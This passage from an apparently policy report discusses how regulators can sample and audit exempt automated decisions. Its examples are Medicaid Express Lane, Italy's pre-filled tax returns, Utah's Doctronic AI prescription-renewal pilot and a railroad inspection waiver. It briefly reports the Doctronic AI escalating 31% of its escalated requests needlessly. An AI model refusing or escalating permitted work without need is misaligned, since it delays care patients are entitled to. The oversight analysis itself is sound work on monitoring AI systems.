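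Forbes reports that Express Lane raised children's Medicaid enrollment by about 6% on average in the states that adopted it, after allowing for changes in the economy and other state policies. Colby and Natzke's *Health Care Utilization Among Children Enrolled in Medicaid and CHIP* found that most children enrolled this way in four states used health services within a year.

Suppose a state has 500,000 children in Medicaid and Express Lane increases enrollment by 6%, or 30,000 children. Suppose also that another 70,000 children come through Express Lane but would have enrolled anyway, and that 10.6% of the 100,000 are potentially ineligible. The state then has 10,600 potentially ineligible enrollees and, if the same rate applies to the 30,000 added children, has gained about 26,800 eligible ones. At the audit's average of roughly $3,300 per potentially ineligible enrollee, the state spends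 about $35 million on these enrollees, or about $1,300 for every eligible child gained.

This probably overstates the harm, because it assumes that caseworkers would have made no mistakes with the 70,000 and that every doubtful enrollee was ineligible. On the other hand, states that only mailed partly completed forms gained few enrollments, so they had less benefit to weigh against their errors. Massachusetts, the source of most of the Medicaid errors, used Express Lane for renewals, so its results may be a poor guide to new enrollments. On balance, the option seems worthwhile, at least in states that automated it. But Congress extended it in 2015 without knowing whether a tenth of the enrollments were doubtful or almost none were.

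The ordinary error measurement would not have settled the question either. PERM measures improper payments, and a child who never applied receives none. It would therefore have counted any ineligible child enrolled through Express Lane as an error, but it did not count the 4.4 million eligible children without coverage. A regulator that measures only wrongful approvals will tend to undervalue a system whose main benefit is reaching people the old process missed.

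### Returning exempt outputs to the ordinary sample

Forbes also suggested to the commission that Express Lane cases be put back into PERM. A combined sample would be cheaper for the states. CMS told the inspector general in 2016 that it would develop a method for a separate error rate and that its proposed new PERM rules would no longer exclude these cases.

A combined sample is much better than nothing, but it may contain very few exempt outputs. If a state reviews 400 payments and 5% of them are for Express Lane children, only 20 of the reviewed cases are exempt. If their true error rate is 10%, the state would expect to find two errors, but could find none or five by chance. If nobody has tagged the 20 cases, the state can't separate their error rate from the overall rate.

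Under the 2017 rule, PERM reviewers sample payments rather than people, which suits a program meant to measure misspent money. In pilot tests, this produced more cases from groups that use a lot of health care. Express Lane enrollees use slightly less care than others, according to Forbes, so where a state pays for each service separately, they will be sampled less often than their share of enrollment would suggest. A regulator that cares about every wrong decision, including those that cost little money, has to sample decisions rather than payments.

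The 2017 rule also transferred the PERM eligibility reviews to a federal contractor from the states, which had often misread the instructions or applied them inconsistently. Under the rule, the contractor may record a payment as an error if the state cannot supply the documents for the review, so losing the evidence doesn't improve a state's error rate.

The rule ended PERM's separate review of refusals, but it requires states to review at least 200 refusals in each program during a two-year project between PERM measurements. CMS also accepted a commenter's suggestion that states check whether their efforts to reduce errors were causing more wrongful refusals. But PERM measures each state only once every three years, and the eligibility rate doesn't change until the next measurement. A three-year gap may be tolerable for a program whose rules change slowly, but an AI system could go through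 several versions in that time.

### Italy's pre-filled tax return

Since 2015, Italy's tax agency has offered employees and pensioners pre-filled tax returns. The figures come from employers and from third parties such as banks, insurers and, since the second year, doctors and pharmacies. Article 5 of Legislative Decree 175/2014 offers relief from the "formal check" as an incentive to use these returns. In this check, the agency asks for receipts and other documents to support the return. How much of the check remains depends on who changes the return.

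- **Unchanged.** The agency does not ask for documents on deductions that third parties reported. It can still check whether the taxpayer meets the personal conditions for a deduction, such as whether a home with a mortgage is really the taxpayer's main residence.
- **Changed by the taxpayer.** Originally, any change that affected income or tax cancelled this exemption for the whole return. Under the later rules, the exemption survives for figures the taxpayer left alone, and the agency can ask for the documents behind the changed ones.
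- **Changed through an adviser.** The agency directs the document check at the tax assistance center or professional who filed the return, and it can cover third-party figures that nobody altered. Since 2022 there has been an exception for unchanged health expenses, provided the adviser has compared them with the detailed records. The taxpayer still owes any missing tax.

In all three cases, the agency can run its automatic checks on the return and investigate income that nobody reported.

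The relief is narrow, and the Danish results on third-party data support it. The adviser rule is also sensible, because a professional who changes a return can collect the receipts more easily than an official can two years later.

But the relief also rewards people for accepting the return unchanged, even if it is wrong. Suppose a pharmacy reports €900 of medical costs for someone who spent €600. Correcting the figure shrinks the deduction and may lead the agency to ask for receipts, while accepting it avoids both. Italy's later rules reduce this problem, because correcting one figure no longer exposes all the others to checks, but they do not remove it.

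About 1.4 million people filed the pre-filled form themselves in 2015, and the number has since grown to several million a year. The tax agency also reports the share of filers who accept the form unchanged, which has risen. It does not appear to have published an error rate for those returns. Italy's official report on tax evasion estimates losses for whole taxes and kinds of income, so it cannot show how often an accepted deduction was wrong.

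A rising acceptance rate could mean that the figures have become more accurate, that people have stopped reading them, or that more people have noticed errors in their favor and kept quiet. Article 5 makes no exception for a random sample, so the agency cannot ask a few thousand of these taxpayers for their receipts. It could still examine the third parties' records, which would reveal a pharmacy's mistakes but not whether a taxpayer's personal circumstances ruled out a deduction.

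### Whether people correct mistakes in their favor

Experiments suggest that regulators should not rely on people to correct such mistakes. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) gave British taxpayers an online tax-filing task with some forms pre-filled. Compliance fell when the pre-filled figures understated a participant's income. In *Less Cheating?*, Fochmann, Müller and Overesch (2021) found that correctly pre-filled forms made people more honest, but the effect of a wrong figure depended on whom the error favored.

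Participants in such experiments report income assigned by the researchers, and the stakes are small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real tax returns. But the direction is plausible, because someone who leaves a wrong figure in place hasn't written anything false and can claim not to have noticed.

Pre-filling can also correct errors that hurt the taxpayer. *The Use of Third-Party Information Reporting for Tax Deductions* (Gillitzer and Skov, 2018) examines Denmark's decision to have charities report donations directly to the tax authority. The number of people claiming the deduction roughly doubled. Many donors had apparently been paying too much tax, and audits that look for unpaid tax would not have found their errors.

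A tax authority could test this on real returns without planting any mistakes, because banks and pharmacies sometimes correct their reports after people have filed. Suppose an authority finds 1,000 returns with figures that later proved wrong, 500 in the taxpayer's favor and 500 against. If taxpayers had corrected 400 of the errors against them but only 50 of those in their favor, then most people read the form, and their acceptance is weak evidence that it is right.

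The same applies to any AI system whose users can object to its outputs. A firm will complain if the system wrongly finds a violation, but probably not if it misses one. Complaints and corrections help the regulator find errors that hurt the user, but it needs a random sample to find the rest.

### The minimum record

At a minimum, the regulator has to tag every exempt output, sample the tagged outputs separately and publish the results. The Express Lane audits show how each of these steps can go wrong.

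The system should attach the tag automatically when it makes the decision. Alabama's caseworkers entered the code by hand, and all three people the state wrongly listed had the code even though they no longer received food stamps. The tag must also record how the decision was actually made. New Jersey listed someone whose tax records it had tried and failed to match, and Georgia supplied a list of everyone referred to its program, not just those enrolled through Express Lane. For an AI system, the tag should include the version that produced the output, so that an average across versions doesn't hide a fault in one of them.

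The operator has to keep the evidence behind each decision for as long as the regulator may want to review it. If the operator replaces its computer system, as the office in Massachusetts did, it should first prove that it can still retrieve a random selection of old files.

The sample needs a written method before relief begins, including a definition of an error and the name of whoever does the reviews. The regulator should also sample the outputs that are not exempt, after they have been through their usual audits, so that both rates count only errors that nobody caught. A hypothetical quarterly report might look like this:

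| Group | Outputs | Reviewed at random | Wrong | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 20,000 | 500 | 10 | 15 |
| Not exempt | 30,000 | 500 | 20 | 5 |

The error rate is between 2% and 5% for the exempt outputs and between 4% and 5% for the others, depending on how many of the cases with missing evidence are wrong. The exempt outputs may therefore have half the error rate of the others or be no better, and the quickest way to learn which would be to find the 15 missing files. The report would have shown a clear success if it had left those files out, or no difference if it had counted them as errors without saying so.

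The regulator should publish these counts with the rate, so outsiders can see how much of the rate depends on missing paperwork or a handful of cases. It should also publish on a fixed date, even if nobody drew a sample. For Express Lane, a blank entry in 2011 would have shown outsiders that the method was missing two years before the option was first due to expire.

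## Deciding how many outputs to keep checking

A regulator that samples exempt outputs has to choose how many to check. Utah made this choice for an AI system that renews prescriptions, in a pilot run by the company Doctronic that began in January 2026. Under Doctronic's agreement with the state, physicians check every renewal at first and later check between 5% and 10% of them. These numbers can be used to calculate how much a regulator learns from a sample of a given size.

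### The agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic's AI extends prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label, and the system checks Surescripts, a prescription data network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If the renewal seems appropriate, the system sends it to the patient's pharmacy. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a physician.

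The contract, signed in October 2025 and published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the memorandum gives as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests matter.

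State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Through the state's regulatory sandbox, Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce unlicensed-practice rules against the AI, or unprofessional-conduct rules against physicians who merely lend their names to the renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. It also waived some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Patients can still sue, and either the state or the company can end the arrangement at any time.

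### What the 250 counts

The agreement has three phases.

| Phase | When it applies | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterward |
| 3 | From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, a figure that fits phase three. But the agreement requires physicians to review every case in phase two, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also describes a clinician reviewing each prescription soon after it is issued.

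The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since changed the rule so that each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. (The same page gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't match the signed agreement.) If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. The state must still approve the move.

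The agreement lists physicians' rate of agreement with the AI as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which covers psychiatric drugs, sets minimums. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The table converts the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* into cases per 1,000 requests.

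| What the AI did | What physicians concluded | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | First physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second approved (6%) | 43 |
| | Neither physician approved (3%) | 22 |
| Escalated to a physician (28%) | Escalation was appropriate (69%) | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

These early figures come from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The figures are still encouraging in one respect, because the system's most common fault was sending too many patients to a doctor. The state welcomed this caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

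The state's figure of 97% adds the second physician's approvals to the first's. The second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reread the approved cases and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals. The first physician's approval rate of 91% is the fairer figure because it reflects one physician's review of every case.

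Doctronic had a much higher figure before the launch. The company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, which Doctronic's two founders co-wrote and the agreement cites. The system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%.

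The two studies measured different things, so the drop from 99% to 91% doesn't show that the system got worse. In urgent care, two plans can align if both amount to rest and a painkiller. In the pilot, a physician had to decide whether one particular drug was safe to continue on the information available, and could ask for a blood test first. The 91% also leaves out the escalated cases. With those included, physicians agreed with what the AI did in 84.8% of requests. The urgent-care study was weak evidence for renewals because it did not test them.

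### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. They had learned of the program only after it launched. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals without a physician's review at the time of renewal.

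The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board was mainly concerned about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing each case.

The state's policy office made a better argument in its memorandum of 6 May. It pointed out that human renewals are often cursory too, and that a covering clinician working through a queue of requests seldom looks closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. But the office also conceded that missing information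 matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot targets. It had no precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, so nobody can yet compare the AI's error rate with theirs.

A review of renewals would miss some harm. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a checkup. If a patient's renewals are all correct but a doctor never sees the lump on their neck, no sample of renewals will show that the lump was missed.

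The Stanford summary, published in March, also criticized the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, mentions a third-party evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's data. It also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

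About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Its first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision from the state. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by 9 October the wider experiment had grown to include Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

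### What 250 clean reviews prove

The arithmetic of the entry test also applies to these reviews. If physicians check n renewals and find no errors, the regulator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 250 checks, that limit is 1.2%.

At an error rate of 1.2%, a system that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 1,200 mistakes. If all 1,250 reviews in phases one and two found no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.24%, or 240 mistakes a year.

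Real reviews are rarely spotless. The table gives the approximate 95% limit when physicians find a few errors.

| Errors found | Upper limit after 250 reviews | Upper limit after 1,250 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 0.84% |

Legion's two stages together make a fairly demanding test. The first requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass this stage about 13% of the time, but it would then almost certainly fail the second, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have failed the first stage.

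The 3/n rule assumes that the reviewed cases resemble the later ones. The first 250 patients may differ from later ones, since people who volunteer for AI renewals in the first months are probably younger or more comfortable with technology. Utah's policy office acknowledges that it doesn't know how its users differ from other patients.

The rule also assumes that errors are independent, which is why it matters whether the state counts patients or prescriptions. Doctronic says many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI fails to learn that a patient has developed kidney disease, it may wrongly renew all three. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of prescriptions by

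1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of prescriptions per patient and r measures how strongly errors cluster within a patient, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 2.5 prescriptions per patient and r at 0.5, 250 prescriptions are worth only about 143 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1.2% to 2.1%. The state could avoid the problem by counting one prescription per patient.

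Counting within each medication group is clearly better than the original rule. When 250 prescriptions are spread over 192 drugs, physicians might see a particular blood thinner only five times, and five clean reviews are consistent with an error rate as high as 45%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60% here because it works well only when n is above about 30.) But a group can still qualify mainly on reviews of its safer drugs. The agreement's blood thinner class contains five drugs, including aspirin. If aspirin made up 200 of the 250 prescriptions, the class could qualify with little evidence on the other four.

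### The chance of catching a mistake

In phase three, physicians will review between 5% and 10% of renewals. If k renewals are wrong and physicians check a random share f, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With a 10% sample, 22 errors must occur before physicians have a 90% chance of catching at least one, compared with 45 for a 5% sample. At the lower end of the agreement's range, roughly twice as many patients therefore get a wrong renewal before physicians are likely to notice.

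Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 0.5% of them, or five, wrong. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of catching at least one error in a given month, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance, so at either rate the audit would miss all five in most months.

A random sample is a poor defense against rare but disastrous mistakes. If the system makes one potentially fatal mistake in a year, a 10% sample has a 10% chance of including it. For these cases the regulator has to rely on other defenses, such as pharmacists' objections, hospital records and firm limits on what the system may do. Doctronic's agreement allows pharmacists to send any AI renewal back to a physician, and the label on each renewal shows that it came from an AI.

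The accuracy of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of outputs checked, rather than the percentage. Checking 10% of 500 renewals means checking 50, and if those show no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 6%. Checking 10% of 50,000 means checking 5,000, which would lower the limit to 0.06%. A rule written only as a percentage therefore gives the weakest evidence when the program is small and new. Utah could require checks on 10% of renewals or 250 a month, whichever is larger, and on all of them if there are fewer than 250. Once the program reached 250 renewals a month, a month with no errors would bring the limit down to 1.2% or lower, and any single mistake would still have at least a 10% chance of being caught as the program grew.

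### Dodge's plan for adjusting the checks

With a fixed sample, physicians review the same share of renewals whether the system is performing well or badly. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factory production lines that automatically adjusts the amount of checking.

1. Check every output until i in a row are free of errors.
2. Then check only a random share f.
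3. As soon as a check finds an error, go back to step 1.

Utah's phases start much like this, but the original agreement counts the patients processed, whether or not their renewals were correct. It also doesn't provide for an automatic return to full review, although Utah's newer pilots do after a severe adverse event.

Dodge worked out how much checking the plan requires. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a spell of full checking covers on average

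(1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i)

outputs before i clean ones come in a row. A spell of sampling then covers 1/(fp) outputs on average before a check finds an error. Putting the two spells together, the average share checked is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

With i = 250, f = 10% and an error rate of 1%, a spell of full checking lasts about 1,134 outputs and a spell of sampling lasts 1,000, of which physicians check 100. They check 1,234 of every 2,134 outputs, or about 58%. If they correct every error in the outputs they check, the only errors that get through are in the other 42%, and these make up 0.42% of all outputs.

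| True error rate | Share checked under Dodge's plan | Undetected under Dodge's plan | Undetected with a fixed 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| 1% | 58% | 0.42% | 0.90% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.11% | 1.80% |

An accurate system is excused from nearly all the checking the plan can waive, while one with a 2% error rate stays under almost full review. The undetected error rate peaks at about 0.44%, when the true rate is a little over 0.8%, and then falls because the plan requires so much more checking. A regulator can therefore promise a long-run ceiling on undetected errors without knowing how accurate the system is, which it couldn't do with a fixed sample.

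The plan also gives the developer a stronger incentive to reduce errors. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces its physicians' reviews by about half, whereas a fixed sample would require the same number of reviews at either rate.

However, the ceiling depends on catching errors before they do harm. A factory inspector can pull a faulty part off the line, but in Utah's phases two and three, the patient may have taken the drug by the time a physician reads the file. It is still possible to stop the next refill and warn the patient, but the undetected rate in the table then understates how many people were exposed.

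Delay also weakens the plan. Dodge's calculation assumes that full checking resumes immediately after an error. If physicians read the sample once a month, the system might issue another 1,000 renewals before anyone sees the faulty one. At a 1% error rate, the share checked would then fall from 58% to 43%, and undetected errors would rise from 0.42% to 0.57%. Reading the sample weekly would recover most of the difference with little extra work, because the physicians would read the same number of files.

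The regulator also has to decide what counts as an error. If every request for more information counted, the error rate would be 9% of Doctronic's recommended renewals, and full checking would in practice never end. Even if only the 3% that neither physician approved counted, it would take about 68,000 reviews on average to get 250 in a row without an error. That may be the right result if those renewals were really unsafe. If most reflected harmless differences of opinion, the regulator should define an error more narrowly before it starts counting, for example as a renewal that an independent panel would have refused.

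A shorter run would be easier to achieve but would catch fewer errors. With i = 50 and the same 1% error rate, physicians would check only 16% of outputs and 0.84% would go through with errors, barely better than with a fixed sample.

### Checking dangerous drugs more often

Wrongly renewing a prescription for a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while the same mistake with vitamin E rarely matters. So it makes sense to divide the outputs into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate.

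Utah's policy office has already taken steps toward this. It has removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, as it proposed in May, and has also removed butalbital, a headache drug. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, it proposed screening questions about bleeding before every refill, a first fill of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. It also proposed a visit at day 60 for long-term prednisone, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for the diuretic chlorthalidone. These proposals add medical checks on the patient, but a regulator can use the same reasoning to set sampling rates for reviews.

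Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians can review 1,000 of them. The table compares a flat 10% sample with one that concentrates on the dangerous drugs.

| Group | Renewals | Reviews at a flat 10% | Reviews by risk | Errors found in reviews by risk | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 50 | 500 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium risk | 2,500 | 250 | 250 | 5 | 50 |
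| Low risk | 7,000 | 700 | 250 | 1 | 28 |

The flat sample would probably have missed all five high-risk errors, since each had a 10% chance of selection. The risk-based sample would have caught all five without extra reviews. If a high-risk error does $10,000 of harm on average and a low-risk error does $100, reviewing one high-risk output prevents about $100 of harm, compared with about 40 cents for a low-risk output.

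The regulator then has to weight the results, because physicians deliberately looked where errors were more common or more serious. They found 11 errors in 1,000 reviews, or 1.1%, but adding up the estimated errors for each group gives 83 in 10,000, or 0.83%. The low-risk group still needs some random checks, because its 28 estimated errors are based on a single case and because somebody may have put a drug in the wrong group.

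The groups should depend on facts known before the review, such as the drug, the patient's age and the number of other medicines. Doctronic has used a published scale to rate the severity of its disagreements with physicians after the review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none of the cases in an early update rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are useful, but a company has some reason to rate its own mistakes as mild, and ratings made after a review can't be used to choose which cases to review.

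Escalated requests need their own stratum. Needless caution can also do harm, because a patient who can't renew a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. Doctronic has said it can "tune the system" to approve more of these requests. If it approved every request whose escalation physicians called overly cautious, its approvals would rise from 72% of requests to about 81%. The extra renewals would be the borderline cases, and the phase-one results would be weak evidence of how well the tuned system handles them. Until there are enough results to judge, the state could require physicians to review every renewal that the old version would have escalated.

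The agreement also has an AI model review every patient interaction. Renewals it flags could form another high-priority group. Physicians should still read a random sample of the rest, since the reviewing model may miss the same problems as the first model.

### Correcting for reviewers who miss errors

So far the physicians have caught every error they looked at. Suppose instead that they catch only a share d. An error rate measured from their reviews then has to be divided by d, and the limit after n clean reviews becomes 3/(n × d). If physicians catch 80% of errors, 250 clean reviews allow a true rate of 1.5%. If they catch half, the figure is 2.4%. The chance that a sample catches at least one of k errors also falls, to

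1 − (1 − f × d)^k

so a 10% sample read by physicians who catch half the errors is no better than a 5% sample read perfectly.

Careless reviewing does the most damage under Dodge's plan, because missed errors count as clean outputs and so end full checking sooner. With a 1% error rate and the earlier settings, physicians who catch 80% of errors end up checking 45% of outputs, and 0.64% of all outputs go through with errors. If they catch half, they check only 28%, and 0.86% go through with errors, almost as many as with a fixed sample. A physician who approved everything would end full checking after 250 cases, and it would never return. In phase one of Utah's pilot, the reviewers worked for the company that stood to gain from lighter review. That is a good reason to have outsiders check their work, though it doesn't mean they were careless.

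Reviewers also object to outputs that are right. If they wrongly question a share a of the correct outputs, the true error rate is

(observed rate − a) / (d − a)

Doctronic's first physicians questioned 9% of recommended renewals. If they caught 80% of errors and never raised a false alarm, the true error rate was about 11%. If they also questioned 6% of the good renewals, it was 4%, and if they questioned 9%, it was zero. The published agreement rates don't show which of these is right.

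A regulator can estimate d by rechecking files that reviewers passed, as in the benefits office example. It can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, d is about 80%, though with so few cases it could plausibly be from 66% to 90%. The planted cases have to look ordinary, or reviewers will check them more carefully than the rest.

Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to have two reviewers check the same outputs independently. Suppose both read the same 1,000 renewals. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 16, including 12 that the first also found. The first reviewer caught 75% of the second's errors, so the first's 20 are probably about 75% of the total. That makes roughly 27 errors, of which the two together found 24. Utah's newer pilots for diagnosing and treating minor conditions require two independent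 physicians to approve every prescription in the first stage, so the state could do this calculation without any extra reviews. It couldn't do so with Doctronic's figures, because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned.

This method fails when both reviewers miss errors for the same reason. Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the file would look fine to every physician, and the estimate of missed errors would still be low.

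To find such errors, someone has to collect the information again. For a small random sample, perhaps 100 renewals a quarter, a physician could phone the patient and look at the full medical record, with consent. Utah's policy office has proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share these records or accept a free telehealth visit, but patients may refuse both. Those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the regulator should report how many refused and try to reach some of them by phone. If 100 of these checks found no errors, that would only show that the error rate is below about 3%, but the checks would cover mistakes that no number of desk reviews could find.

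## Writing the conditions that bring inspections back

Measuring errors protects people only if a bad result has consequences. A reversion trigger is a threshold that restores the original audits when measured errors cross it. A useful model text is the five-year waiver that the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) granted on 5 December 2025 to railroads that measure the shape of their track by machine every month. These railroads may cut visual inspections from twice a week to once, but they must resume the second weekly inspection if the machine finds too many defects.

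The waiver relies on automated measurement, not AI, but a regulator could adapt most of its terms to an AI system. FRA (2025) set twelve conditions that every participating railroad must meet.

### What the machine measures

The equipment rides on a locomotive or railcar, often in an ordinary train. Its sensors measure the distance between the rails, the difference in their heights, and how straight and level each one is. According to FRA's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs*, a 2021 report to Congress, the equipment measures the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools is more likely to get within an eighth of an inch.

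The machine does not examine the parts that hold the track in shape. Inspectors look for rotten ties (the beams under the rails), missing spikes, damaged switches, blocked drains and objects on the line. In a letter published by Gillibrand's Senate office (2025), twelve senators who opposed the waiver counted 17 kinds of defect besides geometry.

Railroads also use systems that photograph the track, and some of these rely on machine learning. But FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a later report to Congress, said such newer systems had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. It added that no combination of existing technologies could detect every defect the safety rules cover.

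### What the railroads asked for

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, applied for the waiver in April 2025. FRA granted a smaller concession.

| Term | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Inspector travels along each track | Once a month | Every two weeks, as before |
| Deadline for protecting severe defects | 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
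| Deadline for protecting other geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours after notification |
| Full inspections return | After two consecutive months over a limit | The next inspection week |

A railroad can protect a defect by slowing the trains instead of repairing the track at once. BNSF, a large freight railroad, had already met the shorter deadlines under an earlier waiver, and FRA saw no reason to lengthen them. FRA chose weekly inspections because most of the earlier tests had used that frequency, and it wanted wider experience before going further. It also decided that two months over a limit was too long, given the risk of derailment.

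### How quickly inspections return

FRA assigns each track a class, which sets its speed limit, and faster classes have stricter geometry limits. A defect counts toward the trigger if the track would have to drop at least one class to comply, and it is severe if the track would have to drop two or more. The railroad divides its lines into groups, and the trigger applies separately to each.

1. The railroad tests all main track and sidings at least once a month.
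2. By the Saturday after a test, it calculates the number of defects per 100 miles tested.
3. If there are more than 2.0 defects or more than 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles, twice-weekly inspections resume in that group on Sunday.
4. They continue until both rates are back within the limits.

If track starts to deteriorate the day after a monthly test, about five weeks could pass before the second inspection returns. AAR's version would have added at least another month. FRA's rule is also automatic, so the railroad can't delay the inspections by disputing whether the problem is serious enough.

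Returning to lighter inspection is easier, because it takes only one good test. A railroad close to the limit could therefore switch back and forth from month to month. Dodge's factory plan required a run of clean results first, and a regulator could require two good tests in a row.

The 24-hour deadline also allows more delay than it seems to, because it starts only once a qualified railroad employee has reviewed the data. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no limit in hours. If the machine passes over a defect on Monday and the employee confirms it on Wednesday, trains could run over it at full speed until Thursday, which means about 90 trains on a line with 30 a day.

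### Checking the railroad's figures

A railroad could lower its defect rate by imposing a temporary speed limit just before a test, because slower track is held to looser standards. FRA forbids railroads to do this and then lift the limit without making repairs. It does encourage them to slow trains over bad track until they have fixed it. This is safer, but the defect rate can then stay low while more of the network needs repair. The regulator should therefore publish the number of miles under temporary speed limits next to the defect rate.

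Employees can also reject machine readings they judge to be wrong. This is reasonable because sensors do malfunction, but each rejection lowers the rate. FRA's list of required monthly data does not include the number of rejected readings, and adding it would take little effort.

Railroads must send FRA a report within the first five days of each month, covering inspections, defects, missed tests and derailments. FRA has promised to publish the reports with its own analysis. It may also run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results. The comparison can expose a faulty machine or altered data, but it won't reveal rotten ties, because FRA's vehicles also measure geometry.

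### The evidence before the waiver

Six large railroads ran test programs between 2018 and 2022. According to the 2021 report to Congress, no geometry-related derailments had occurred on any of the test lines by then. FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections* reports that BNSF's rate of geometry defects fell by 63% on one route and that Norfolk Southern's defect rate fell nearly fivefold.

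These results are good evidence for using the machine but much weaker evidence for cutting visual inspections. If a railroad measures track geometry more often and repairs the defects it finds, the geometry should improve regardless of how often inspectors visit. To isolate the effect of fewer visits, FRA would need to compare lines that have the same machine testing but different numbers of visual inspections. Several railroads, including CSX in its 32-month program, never went below the legal minimum number of inspections during their tests.

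FRA concluded in 2023 that the tests had shown potential safety benefits from the machine. Its advisory working group, which included railroads and unions, could not agree on what to recommend. FRA had meanwhile refused to extend some of the programs. A federal appeals court called its reasoning in BNSF's case "arbitrary and capricious", according to *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, an article from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favors the technology.

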